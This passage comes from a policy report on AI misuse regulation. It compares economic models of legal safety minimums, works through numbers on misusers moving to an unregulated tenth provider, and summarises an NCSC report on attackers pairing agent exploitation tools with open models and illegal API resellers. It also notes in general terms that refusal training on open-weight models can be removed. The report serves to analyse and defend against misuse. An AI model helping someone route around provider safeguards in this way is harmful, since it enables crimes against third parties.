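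In this example, legal minimums on both companies raise safety and profits. A promise alone could not achieve this, because once the developer had done 0.50, the firm would earn more by adding 0.25 than by adding the 0.50 it had promised. The law requires both companies to do their share, which Laufer and colleagues suggest may help explain why some companies call for regulation.

In Tsoy's model of a provider and several competing firms, a minimum does not backfire in this way. A minimum below what the firms would choose anyway changes nothing, and a higher one never reduces anyone's safety work. He attributes the difference to Laufer and colleagues' simpler cost formula and to their treatment of competition and bargaining. The order of events probably matters too, because Tsoy's provider negotiates its fee after doing its safety work, so doing less work would lower the fee. In Laufer and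 colleagues' model, the developer's share is settled before that work. Tsoy's results assume perfect enforcement, and he finds that a very strict minimum could drive the provider out of the market.

Both models assume that better safety increases revenue or reduces costs. If buyers will pay nothing for a misuse safeguard and nobody would provide it voluntarily, there is no voluntary effort for a weak law to displace. A weak law is more likely to backfire when developers already provide the safeguard for other reasons. For example, if a law required hosts to filter answers but placed no requirements on developers, an open-weight developer might put less effort into refusal training. People who run the model privately would then use a model with weaker refusal training and no host filter.

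### Nine protected providers out of ten

Broad legal coverage matters more for preventing AI misuse than for most product safety, because a misuser can choose the provider with the weakest safeguards. A law that makes nine out of ten car brands safer still protects the people who drive those brands, whereas a law that covers nine out of ten AI providers may protect nobody from a criminal who uses the tenth.

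Suppose misusers make 1,000 attempts a year, spread evenly over ten providers, and every attempt succeeds without safeguards. A law now makes nine of the providers block 90% of attempts, while the tenth still blocks none. If blocked misusers give up, 90 attempts succeed at the nine protected providers and 100 at the tenth, so the law reduces successful misuse from 1,000 attempts to 190, or by 81%.

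If all 810 blocked misusers move to the tenth provider, all 1,000 attempts succeed and the law prevents none of them. The table also shows the case where the tenth provider's model is weaker and attempts there succeed only half the time. Without the law, 950 attempts would then succeed.

| Share of blocked misusers who move to the tenth provider | Successful attempts if its model is equally capable | Successful attempts if its model works half the time |
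|---|---|---|
| None | 190 | 140 |
| 30% | 433 | 262 |
| 50% | 595 | 343 |
| All | 1,000 | 545 |

A provider that the legal minimum misses can still enable a crime if its model is good enough for the task. Writing scam emails takes little capability, so a scammer has many providers to choose from, while someone who needs help that only the strongest models can give has few. Safeguards on the strongest models are therefore useful even if cheaper models have none, at least until the cheaper models catch up.

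Covering the tenth provider would help, but would not stop a persistent misuser. If each of ten providers independently blocked 90% of attempts, someone who tried all ten would have a 65% chance of getting through at least once. Providers could reduce that chance by telling one another about the accounts they ban, so that someone banned by one could not start over at the next.

### What attackers were using in November 2026

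On 24 November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported a marked rise since September in AI-assisted cyberattacks (*Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, 2026). Attackers were using software, originally written for authorised security testing, that lets an AI agent search for weaknesses and exploit them. According to *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026), the NCSC said attackers combined this software with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". Most of the laws described above would not directly cover the open models or the resellers.

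This supports the worry about gaps, but it does not show how many attackers moved to open models because a stricter provider had blocked them. Some may have chosen open models because they were cheap, or because nobody could close their accounts. The reports also give no figures for attackers who used ordinary accounts at large providers.

### What partial coverage can still do

Some people give up when they meet an obstacle. Rob Guerette and Kate Bowers (2009) reviewed 102 evaluations of measures that made particular crimes harder, such as better locks and lighting. Crime moved elsewhere in 26% of the comparisons, and in 27% it fell in places or for targets that the measure did not cover. Changing AI providers is easier than learning to commit crimes in a new neighbourhood, and spammers left China's .cn domains for other endings, so people who misuse AI may be more likely to move.

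Whether misusers find a substitute for a model they cannot get probably depends on who they are. Commey separates well-resourced adversaries, who look for a substitute, from opportunists, who mostly do not. In his baseline, well-resourced adversaries take an average of 1.05 years to find an adequate substitute, and about 61% find one within a year. Opportunists have little chance of finding one. These figures are assumptions, and they describe withholding a model rather than filtering it. The NCSC's report suggests that substitutes for hacking are now easier to find than he assumes. In Commey's model, refusal training on open-weight models still deters some opportunists, even though skilled users can remove it.

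Moving also takes misusers time and money. Running a large open-weight model requires expensive hardware or rented machines, and the owner of those machines may ask for identification. A criminal who pays an unofficial reseller for a strong model may receive a weak one, like the buyers who ordered GPT-5 and apparently got a small open-weight model. A delay of a few weeks may give a software company time to fix the flaw that an attacker wanted to exploit.

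Covered providers can also detect people who try them first. A provider that blocks a suspicious request has a record of the account, which may help investigators even if the person later succeeds elsewhere. The attacks described by the NCSC were easy for the targets to detect, although the NCSC warned that future tools may be stealthier. Monitoring could also expose some illegal resellers. A reseller that really supplies a closed model has to send its customers' requests through accounts with the developer or an official reseller, and hundreds of strangers sharing one account may look unusual.
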